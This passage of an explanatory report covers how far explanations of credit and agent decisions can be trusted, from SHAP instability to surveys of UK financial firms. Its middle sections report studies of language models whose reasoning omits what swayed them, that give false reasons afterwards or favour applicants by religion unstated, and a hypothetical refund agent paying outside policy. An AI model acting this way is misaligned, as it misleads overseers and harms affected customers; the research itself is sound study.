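A counterfactual search starts with a target, such as a risk below 8%, and a list of the inputs that may change. A bank would normally allow changes to income but not to age. The software generates altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and keeps those that reach the target. It then reports the one closest to the original, or several that differ from one another.

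Someone has to define which counterfactual is "closest" to the applicant's current situation. Suppose the applicant would reach the target by earning £6,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. The change in debt is smaller in pounds. But if incomes typically differ by £15,000 between applicants and debts by £5,000, the income change is 0.4 of a typical difference and the debt change is 0.8, so on that scale the software would report the income change. Users can also limit how many inputs change at once and exclude unrealistic combinations, such as a 25-year-old with 20 years at one employer, which the search might otherwise return.

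Counterfactuals are easier to verify than feature attributions, because anyone with access to the model can enter the changed data and see whether the output changes. But a correct counterfactual can still lead a reviewer to check the wrong part of the file. The nurse might also have scored below 8% with a much higher salary, and a loan officer who read only that would have no reason to ask about her employer. Martens and colleagues add that a counterfactual can reveal a bank's threshold. A bank that hides reasons from its staff to prevent gaming, as the Dutch bank did, may therefore be reluctant to show them counterfactuals.

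### How often explanations disagree or change

Attribution methods often rank the inputs differently for the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. Researchers usually measure agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues found median correlations below 0.5 across six methods and four benchmarks.

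That later paper argues that most differences between two methods' feature rankings do not reveal a fault in either method, because the methods calculate different quantities. A reviewer still has to decide which ranking to use. A single method that ranks features differently when rerun with the same settings would be stronger evidence of unreliability.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and case, each time with a new sample of 100 reference people. On a credit dataset of 45,000 people, with a neural network as the model, the top input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, one about credit and one about diabetes, the usual top input stayed first in 96–97% of runs. A bank therefore can't know whether its explanations are stable without measuring them.

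A more careful way of choosing the reference sample reduced the 42.9% to 32%. Another approach replaced the sample with a small set of typical people, which made the results much more consistent between runs. But on the large credit dataset, the resulting top three inputs differed notably from those based on all the training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Consistency between runs is therefore a poor test of accuracy. Explanations were also sometimes unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

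Retraining a model can also change the order in which inputs are ranked by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a test of 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The order was unstable across models for 23% of pairs of inputs, and in the worst pair, each input ranked higher in about half the models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) used credit card data from Taiwan and found that the most and least important inputs kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed ranks. The study covers only one dataset and one type of model, but it suggests that a loan officer should trust the third or fourth reason listed less than the first.

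Switching to a different type of model has a larger effect. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets and examined only cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. SHAP scores from tree-based models agreed fairly well with one another (average correlation 0.68) but less well with those from logistic regression (0.42), the weighted-sum formula behind many scorecards.

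In cases from an income dataset where two models made the same predictions, the main inputs were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, a tree-based model, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. A validator who checked the top inputs for possible sex discrimination would notice a problem only in the logistic regression model.

Thackshanaramana also found that retraining XGBoost with a new seed never changed the order, which seems to contradict the 23% figure. The results probably differ because XGBoost's default settings involve almost no randomness, while the 50 retrained models used random samples of the data. The unchanged order is therefore weak evidence that retraining is harmless.

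When two models reach the same output by different calculations, faithful explanations of them should differ, so a difference between explanations is not necessarily an error. It would be a mistake to read an explanation of a bank's model as a fact about what makes an applicant risky, because the explanation describes only how the model calculated its output.

### When an irrelevant input gets the credit

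Even an exact Shapley calculation can rank an input that has no effect on the output above the one that determines it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs, A and B. If A is yes, the output is 1 whatever B is. If A is no, the output is 1.5 when B is yes and −0.5 when B is no.

When A and B are both yes, the output is 1. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75, rising to 1 when A is yes and 1.25 when B is yes. A adds 0.25 if it comes first (from 0.75 to 1) and subtracts 0.25 if it comes after B (from 1.25 to 1), which averages to a score of 0. B adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after A, so its score is 0.25. A reviewer would see B as the only reason for the output, even though changing B alone has no effect in this case and changing A does.

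SHAP scores correctly divide the gap between 0.75 and 1, but they aren't meant to predict what happens if someone changes B. The meaning of a zero score also depends on how the user defines *v* (*Null importance*, 2026). A loan officer who sees a zero beside an input could wrongly conclude that it doesn't need checking. Validators can guard against this mistake by changing inputs, one at a time and in combination, and rerunning the model.

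Létoffé and colleagues built similar examples with smooth models, so the problem is not confined to yes-or-no inputs. But constructed examples cannot show how often it arises in real credit models. They also compared SHAP with their own alternative, nuSHAP, on 11 datasets. The average similarity between the two tools' top-ranked inputs ranged from 0 to 0.84 across datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since nuSHAP defines importance differently, these figures show that the definition affects the rankings, but not which tool would help a reviewer more.

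### Using a model that people can read

A bank can avoid much of this by using an interpretable model. A scorecard adds up points for each input, so no second algorithm is needed to estimate how much each input contributed. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, though the bank still has to choose which group's average to use.

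The usual objection to simple models is that they perform worse. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated how much profit a retailer would lose by using one to decide which customers get a discount. The data came from a 2003 experiment in which the retailer mailed a $10-off offer to a random subset of 176,961 households. Zhang looked for the most profitable rule that a sales representative could state in one sentence, and compared it with the best complex model, which used deep neural networks.

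The best one-sentence rule had three conditions, all about when and how much a customer had spent in earlier seasons. Its expected profit was 7.5% lower than the complex model's, a difference of 23 cents per customer, which would be $2.3 million for 10 million customers. It still earned 16% more than sending the offer to everyone. Zhang also found that fitting a simple rule directly to the data was more profitable than building a complex model and then simplifying it.

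The 7.5% is an estimate for one promotion and a one-sentence rule. A scorecard with ten or twenty lines is much less restrictive, so a bank could lose less by using one, or more if its data contain many complicated patterns.

Other researchers argue that the loss of accuracy is often small, and the Canadian bodies likewise doubted that complex models are always more accurate. Thackshanaramana's data give a rough estimate of the loss. Across the 24 datasets, logistic regression was right 79.2% of the time on average and XGBoost 82.7%. Both used default settings, so a specialist could probably make either more accurate.

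In 1,000 cases, that is a difference of 35 correct predictions. If a bank chose logistic regression to improve oversight, its reviewers would have to correct 35 more errors per 1,000 cases than they would with XGBoost to reach the same final accuracy, after subtracting any correct predictions they wrongly overrode. That may be realistic for a validator who finds a faulty data field affecting thousands of people, but it would be hard for loan officers checking one file at a time.

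### Measuring explanation quality in production

Companies that keep complex models could monitor the models' explanations as well as their accuracy. Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the ranking varies. One run over 9,000 cases took them about 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, but a bank could limit the repeated runs to a sample of cases or to disputed ones.

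Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, which is the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that make the same prediction. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. A validator can use the score to identify explanations that depend heavily on the choice of model, but a low score doesn't mean that the explanation misrepresents the model the bank uses.

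*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a stability index for business systems and tests it on data about customer departures, credit and staff turnover. On the credit data, LIME's explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, another tree-based model, so a company could consider stability when choosing a model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that its stability measure gives higher scores when the user lowers the threshold for treating two inputs' scores as clearly different, so a company that sets its own threshold can improve its result without improving its explanations.

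A bank could measure the accuracy of explanations more directly by planting a known fault. Validators might put false employment dates into 200 test files, select those where the false date changes the score substantially, and count how often time with employer appears among the top three reasons. They would know the right answer in advance, which is rarely possible when monitoring live cases.

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) is the most elaborate proposal, a set of seven measures and procedures for tracking explanations over time. Its central measure is the share of decisions for which no available explanation reaches a minimum quality score. Half of that score depends on how much of the prediction the top eight SHAP inputs account for, 30% on agreement between SHAP and LIME, and 20% on how consistent explanations for similar cases are from week to week.

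Pathak applied TRACE for a year to a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day, sampling 500 decisions a week. The share of decisions with inadequate explanations rose from 11% to 23%, while the system's accuracy stayed at about 98%. For transactions above $10,000, Pathak reports a share of 62%, a difference not visible in the overall figure. TRACE triggered an intervention in week 39, but the share fell only from 20% to 19% before rising again.

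The published figures do not support Pathak's claim that the trend predicted a breach of the company's limit six months in advance. The final share was 23%, still within the 25% limit. The stated trend of 0.8 percentage points a week would have added about 41 points over the year, but the share rose by 12.

The quality score also measures the wrong properties for catching faults. SHAP and LIME can disagree because they calculate different quantities, and an explanation can be short and stable but still misrepresent how the model works. Pathak studied one system, without a comparison, and did not test whether the scores helped anyone make better decisions or correct more errors.

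## How far explanations from language models and agents can be relied on

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search all start from a fixed list of inputs, such as income, debt and time with employer, and explain a single output. The agent that drafts the bank's credit memos instead reads payslips, emails and web pages of any length and writes several paragraphs. An attribution method can treat every word as an input, but a loan officer could do little with 20,000 word scores for one applicant's file.

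An agent also chooses many of its own inputs, because each lookup depends on what the previous one returned. A feature attribution might attribute the conclusion of the memo about the nurse mostly to the phrase "new job since March". But the agent wrote that phrase itself, and the mistake came from its earlier lookup of her employer.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, tested attribution on an ordinary classification task and on agents. On the classification task, it gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, one consisting of airline customer service tasks. A language model read the record of each run, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked the rules the agent had broken. Failed runs were 2.7 times as likely as successful ones to show the agent losing track of the state of the task.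 Attribution could show which kinds of mistake were associated with failure across many runs, but reliably identifying the mistake in a particular run required the record of that run.

To explain a language model's output, companies use its reasoning text, the sources it cites, records of its actions, and probes of its internal activity.

### Reasoning text

A model's reasoning text does affect its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one predictable entry, such as Einstein for the scientists, which appeared in over 99% of answers. When the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning text giving a reason to leave that entry out, the entry appeared in 7% to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason.

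A language model's explanation can misrepresent its decision in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites factors that did not. A loan officer is unlikely to notice an incomplete explanation, since everything in it may be true and relevant.

Researchers look for omissions in a model's reasoning text by changing something in the input that shifts the answer, then checking whether the text mentions it. They usually ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, and keep only the cases where the answer moved to that option. If the hint moves 30 of 100 answers, and 12 of those 30 reasoning texts acknowledge it, the faithfulness rate is 40%.

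In the best-known early results, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and averaged 69.7%. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

How often models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the type of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor and 35.5% of those that referred to the model's own earlier answer. Hints like the stolen answer key are rare in offices. A loan officer who types "this looks like a decline to me" before asking for an assessment is giving a hint much more like the professor's.

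The higher faithfulness rates of 2026 should not be read as progress. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had put at 39%, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on the judge. When the same 10,276 cases were classified a second way, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. A bank that gets a faithfulness rate from a vendor should ask which hints and which judge were used to measure it.

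Young also compared the reasoning text with the final answer that users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers. A company that stored only the final answers would lose much of this evidence.

The newest test, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026), comes closer to the way agents work. The researchers gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence appeared in identical words either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the user's views, the researchers counted how many of the reasoning texts recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than counting mentions of the user's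 views, because a text can mention a preference without stating that the answer follows it.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. Agents get much of their information from tools, often in raw form, so their reasoning text may be least complete in the cases where a company most relies on it.

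Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant fact did not reliably help. It narrowed the disclosure gap between tools and user messages on seven models and widened it on four, and some of the narrowing occurred because models became worse at disclosing what was in the user's message. Gema and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to look for tailored answers. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the reasoning text along with the conversation and answer raised its score by at most 0.02.

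*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on lending, hiring and university admissions. In the lending test, seven models approved or rejected up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications in paired versions that differed in one attribute. A factor counted as unverbalized if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning text cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

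Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. Gemma 3 27B favoured formal writing by 4.4 points and signs of good English by 4.8. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the debt was described as an insurmountable problem in the reasoning for one version and as outweighed by good credit in the reasoning for the other. A loan officer who saw only one version would probably have found its reasoning convincing.

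The tests used 2025 models and invented applicants. A language model wrote the variations, so some pairs may have differed in more than the intended attribute. The method is still useful to a bank because it doesn't depend on the model's explanations being accurate. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain attributes, their software detected 85% of the planted biases. But like other tests, it covers only the factors that a person or program proposes.

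Some evidence also favours models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, reading a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict what that model will do in a related case. About 7% of explanations from leading models misled every predictor, compared with about 15% for two very small ones. Reasoning text can therefore help a reviewer decide where to look. The officer can check a new job mentioned in the reasoning, for example, but validators still have to test for religion even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

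Asking a model for its reasons afterwards is less reliable. Hao and colleagues asked their three models why they had left out the expected entry. The models disclosed the inserted reason in 14% to 71% of cases when it was plausible, and in 1% to 18% when it was outrageous (hatred of humans). Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting a diversity of scientific fields. An investigator who asks an agent why it approved a loan last week gets newly generated text, which may have little to do with the approval.

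Some vendors show customers only a summary of the reasoning text. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references on the subject of each of 1,000 scholarly papers, first at a low reasoning-effort setting and then at a high one. The share of references they could match to a real publication rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the summaries described more checking. But within each setting, the references were no more reliable when the summary described more checking. The model had no search tool, so it could not look anything up. A summary saying that the model "verified the details" is therefore not a good reason for a reviewer to skip checking the references.

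### Cited sources

A citation records where a reader can supposedly find support for a statement. If the credit memo cites page 2 of a payslip for the nurse's salary, the loan officer can check the figure in a minute. This makes citations especially useful for deciding whether to accept a draft.

Citations help people check a model's claims only if they open the sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models by having them write research reports with links to web pages. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reviewer who only glanced at the linked pages would therefore miss many unsupported claims.

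The share of supported claims fell when the models could search more. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 cut it from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, so a long list of sources is a poor reason to trust a memo. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because a language model did the grading and counted uncertain cases as failures, and the software applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. Newer models may also do better.

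A model may cite a source that supports its claim without having used that source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the source to produce it. For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite any document that supports the answer.

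Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how easily a model's citations change. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the claim that he played the Joker. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

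The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on one based on other web pages. Three versions of the model with extra training in finding correct answers did no better overall. These results show that a citation can depend on matching words. They don't measure how often citations are unfaithful in ordinary use, because all four models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and the passages were altered to attract citations.

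The difference between correct and faithful citations matters more to validators than to loan officers. An officer checking whether the nurse earns what the memo states needs only a correct citation, whether or not the agent took the figure from the application form. But to find out why memos repeatedly contain wrong employment dates, a validator needs to know which document the agent used.

### Traces, and an example of a refund

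A trace can help with that, because it records which documents the agent opened. Suppose a shop refunds items that customers return within 30 days of delivery. A customer asks for a refund on a pair of headphones, and the shop's agent pays. The trace has five entries.

| Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| 1 | Message received: the headphones have stopped working and the customer wants a refund |
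| 2 | Order looked up: £180, delivered 41 days ago |
| 3 | Customer account looked up: a note mentions a complaint to a newspaper last year |
| 4 | Refund policy opened: the customer must send the item back within 30 days |
| 5 | Payment tool called: £180 refunded |

The agent's reasoning text reads: "The headphones are faulty, so the customer qualifies for a refund."

A manager can see from the trace alone that the agent broke the policy. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a systematic way to find such violations. For each requirement, the software infers from the agent's next action whether the agent treated it as met, then looks in the trace for evidence that it was. The agent paid, so it treated both of the shop's requirements as met. The trace shows that the deadline requirement was not met and contains no evidence that the customer sent the headphones back.

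The trace doesn't show why the agent paid. The agent may have paid to avoid another newspaper story, because it miscounted the days, or because it treated faulty goods as an exception. The trace shows that the agent read the note about the newspaper, but not whether the note affected its decision. The reasoning text doesn't mention the note, but this is weak evidence that the note had no effect, because it came from a tool, and Gema and colleagues found the least disclosure for information from tools.

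To find out whether the note affects the agent's decision, the shop could rerun the request 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, in a test system that moves no money. If the agent pays 17 times with the note and 4 times without it, the note is a cause. If it pays 17 times with the note and 16 times without it, the shop should test something else, such as the format of the delivery date.

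How much the shop needs to know depends on the decision. To decide whether to ask for the £180 back, the manager needs only the trace. To prevent late refunds, a developer could make the payment tool reject any request after 30 days, which would work whatever caused the late refund. But if the note caused it, customers who talk to newspapers might still get better treatment within the 30 days, and the shop would find that out only from the rerun.

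Real traces often contain less than this one. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still in development, cover the record of each call to a model. According to OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, the conventions make recording the text of prompts and responses optional because it may contain personal data. A shop that left this option off might know that the agent called a model five times, but not what was in the prompts or responses.

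*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging much more: inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes, rejected plans, and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. Software can log most of these directly, including the fact that an agent retrieved a note, but evidence of the note's influence would have to come from the agent's own account or from a test like the rerun.

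*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, recommends supplementing plain logs with graphs that connect each action to the information it depended on, because logs alone show only what happened and in what order. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a way to test the agent's own account. The agent records its plans, steps and evidence while separate programs capture its tool calls, commands and file changes, and another program compares the two records afterwards. The comparison could expose an agent that reports a check it never ran, but it cannot confirm that the agent acted for the reasons it gave.

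Most traces serve developers, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). A log complete enough to reproduce a fault may still omit what a manager needs to settle a dispute. For instance, a booking log may record the purchase of a ticket but not whether the traveller saw the final fare first. Keeping everything is a poor solution because it exposes customers' and workers' private information to people who don't need it. The paper suggests keeping one record of each action and giving developers, auditors and customers different views of it.

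### Probes of internal activity

A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it produces text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether a concept, such as a customer's anger, is present. Researchers train it on examples with and without the concept. Because the probe doesn't rely on what the model writes, it could in principle detect something the model's written reasoning omits.

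A successful probe shows that a model contains certain information, but the model may not use it. Researchers also try to find the internal parts that cause a behaviour, for instance by changing them and observing the output. Chaduvula and colleagues note that this work still concentrates on a single step of computation, while an agent's mistake may involve many steps, its memory and several tools.

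Hao and colleagues found that activation patterns associated with flattery and deception were strongly active when models gave false reasons for leaving out an entry. This suggests that the false reasons have something systematic in common. It doesn't establish that the models intended to deceive, because a pattern can respond to other features of the same texts.

Probes are mainly useful to developers, some of whom consult them before releasing a model. A bank that rents a model from a vendor usually cannot access its activations. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own computers, its validators could train a probe for applicants' religion and use the result to decide which attributes to test. They would still need paired applications to learn whether religion changed any decisions.

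### What companies want from agent explanations

Elsayed and Jones (*Agentic Explainability at Scale*, April 2026) asked people who govern AI in companies what they need in order to trust agents. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions and interviewed 10 practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents.

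In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated transparent audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave those ratings to automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. Such safeguards, like the shop's payment limit, work without an explanation from the agent. Forty percent rated human oversight of high-impact decisions as highly critical, but this figure excludes those who chose "critical", so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

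The interviewees worried most about losing track of their agents. Employees without technical training can now build agents with simple tools, and some companies have thousands that nobody monitors. An agent often runs with its creator's access rights, so a colleague who uses it may see medical records they have no permission to open. Agents also connect to other companies' agents, which may connect to others. The interviewees wanted to know who is responsible when something goes wrong in such a chain, and who can stop it.

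Elsayed and Jones propose three kinds of documentation to prepare before agents run. An inventory lists every agent, its owner, where it runs and whether it is active. Almost all the interviewees considered this the starting point. An agent card, which extends the model card, records the agent's purpose, owner, risks, degree of autonomy and connections to tools and other agents. It also includes evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. A dependency graph maps the connections so staff can see what else would be affected if one agent failed.

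For agents in operation, the interviewees wanted traces of reasoning and tool calls, a record of the permissions active at the time, and live monitoring with a way to shut an agent down. One said the traces were a "gold-mine" for debugging because they show the reasoning steps behind a decision. The faithfulness tests give good reason to doubt that reasoning text shows how a decision was made.

An inventory or a dependency graph avoids this problem because it records what exists and how it is connected, which staff can check against the company's systems. But it explains much less. The shop's inventory would show who owned the refund agent, and the agent's card would show that it could read account notes and make payments, but neither would show that the note had influenced a refund. A careful reader of the card might still ask why a refund agent needs to see the notes, and remove that access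 before anything went wrong.

The study measures demand for these tools, not their effect. It gives no details of how the executives were chosen, and Credo AI has a commercial interest in the result. The study includes a prototype card for a security monitoring agent, but no test of whether people who used the card found more faults. A company could test this by planting unnecessary permissions in 40 agents, giving reviewers cards for half of the agents, and comparing how many of the permissions they found in each half.

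## Surveys and interviews on what companies adopt and what they do with it

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 81% of the surveyed firms that already used AI had an explainability method. The Bank and another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 118 firms in 2024, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The most common method was feature importance (72%), a general ranking of a model's inputs, followed by SHAP (64%). More than half of the firms used at least three methods.

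About 88 of the 118 firms used AI, so the 81% comes to roughly 72 firms. The large UK banks in the survey had a median of 39 AI use cases each, and a bank would have counted the same whether it ran SHAP on one use case or all of them. A firm would also have counted if its developers used SHAP to debug models and no loan officer saw the results.

Many firms with an explainability method did not report fully understanding their AI. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% reported complete understanding and 46% only partial understanding. Since 34% is about 34 firms, at least 38 of the 72 firms with a method did not report complete understanding. The Bank of England attributes the lack of understanding largely to the use of models from other companies. A firm may know little about the models it buys even if it can explain its own thoroughly.

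Explainability tools look much rarer in company reports. In *Strategic Adoption of Trustworthy and Explainable AI in Organizations*, Mahuni (2026) examined annual reports, sustainability reports and regulatory filings from about 245 listed companies in several industries. Only a minority disclosed using interpretability tools, model validation frameworks or algorithmic audits. Both results can be right, because banks are under more pressure to explain their models than most companies, and a company that uses SHAP has little reason to mention it in an annual report.

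### More systems from vendors

The two regulators' next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), had 196 respondents. Of these, 105 answered the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Firms now get more of their AI from other companies, especially the systems they consider most important ("high-materiality" systems).

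| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality systems from third parties | 35% | 53% |

The regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons between the surveys.

Firms know far less about the AI systems they buy than about those they develop. In *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, Wraight (2026) reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they developed themselves, but only 24% had deep knowledge of third-party AI. Most (81%) relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. A vendor might assure a bank that its fraud model is accurate overall, but an employee reviewing a frozen account needs to know why the model flagged that customer. The bank could try using LIME to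 find out, but the vendor may not allow the thousands of model runs it requires.

AI policies are also more common than the checks that should accompany them. In the full survey, 94% of firms reported firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half periodic reviews of their systems. Roughly 45 firms therefore had a policy but no ongoing monitoring.

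Human reviewers still make most of the decisions at these firms. DIGIT reports that 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, mostly to support people's decisions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement.

The 81% figure for explainability methods may not hold for these newer systems. In 2024 the most common models were gradient-boosted trees (32% of use cases), which work well with SHAP. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17%. By 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of reported systems.

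In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), several industry participants argued that validators can't rely on the traditional approach of understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs when the model is complex. Some wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do.

How much executives value transparency seems to depend on the question. Most of the 370 executives whom Elsayed and Jones surveyed rated audit trails for agents as critical. But in the research company FT Longitude's mid-2026 survey of 300 bank executives in 31 countries, 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). This is a weak commitment, since they didn't have to decide how much transparency to give up. The survey's sponsors, Microsoft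 and the software company SAS, sell AI. In a global survey of AI in finance described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, the top perceived risk was data privacy, named by 73% of respondents, and opacity and lack of explainability were among the other leading risks.

### From improvisation to routine

Most of the evidence on what employees do with the tools comes from interviews. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues published a review of 161 studies of responsible AI in industry, a field that includes explainability, fairness, privacy and safety. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, which had an average of 27 participants each.

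In one early study, Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners with experience in explainable AI and found that they often invented their own methods because their companies had no set process. In other early work, researchers showed practitioners toolkits for fairness or interpretability, and many had never used or heard of such tools.

Studies since 2023 describe more settled routines. Practitioners in Germany told Habiba and colleagues (2025) that they faced formal explainability requirements from regulators, clients, risk managers and their companies' own ethics policies. Many practitioners now adapt SHAP and LIME to highlight the inputs that matter most to their readers. Some companies audit the transparency of their own models, and some include good documentation in employees' performance targets.

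The evidence for this shift comes mostly from comparing different people in different years. Companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI, so later studies may have included more specialists, who would know the tools anyway. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this change in attitudes may not mean they used more tools. Most of the 161 studies concern predictive models, so the new routines may not extend to generative AI.

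Training has not kept up, and more than 120 of the studies found that even people with responsible AI duties often lacked the necessary expertise. Developers struggled to present SHAP or LIME results to managers and compliance staff, who had trouble turning company policies into instructions that developers could follow.

More than 120 studies also reported too little organisational support. Responsible AI teams were short of staff and often had to fit their checks into the product team's schedule and budget, so some could check only superficially for bias. Start-ups had the most difficulty because they were under pressure to survive and had no dedicated teams. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming box-ticking.

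More than 100 studies also found that toolkits, guidelines and policies were too general for the systems people were building. In response, researchers in 19 studies proposed tools for particular industries, applications or stages of development, and many designed them with practitioners. Bogucka and colleagues, for example, worked with developers and compliance specialists on a template for assessing an AI system's impact. Users praised it for meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act and fitting into their existing process. Their praise suggests that people will use the template, but it doesn't show that the template will help them find more problems.

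Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and ask them questions. The review left out studies that involved only crowdworkers, academics or the public sector, so researchers have run many more experiments on explanations than these two. But the literature on practitioners in companies consists almost entirely of what they say about their own work. A loan officer who tells an interviewer that she reads the explanations and finds them useful can't report the wrong scores she never noticed.

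### Why people consult a tool or ignore it

Yu, Talwalkar and two colleagues interviewed 11 professionals and 5 researchers who had worked closely with such professionals. Seven of the 16 complained that AI decisions are more opaque than human ones, which makes mistakes harder to identify. One said that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a probation officer who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but can't question an AI score for the same risk.

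Doctors have a similar difficulty, because they are used to discussing hard cases with colleagues and most decision tools give them a single recommendation. Interviewees were more positive about chatbots, which let them ask follow-up questions. But Hao and colleagues found that models often give unrelated reasons when asked to explain an earlier answer, so a doctor could find a chatbot's answers satisfying and still learn nothing about why it made its recommendation.

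People said they avoided AI because it was opaque, but also because they worried about legal liability, extra work and the effects on patients or clients. Adding an explanation panel to a tool may therefore do little to increase its use if staff mainly worry about who takes the blame for a mistake. Familiarity made some people more willing to use AI. One interviewee said that doctors who initially avoided it became more interested after their hospital introduced a secure language model.

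### Misread charts

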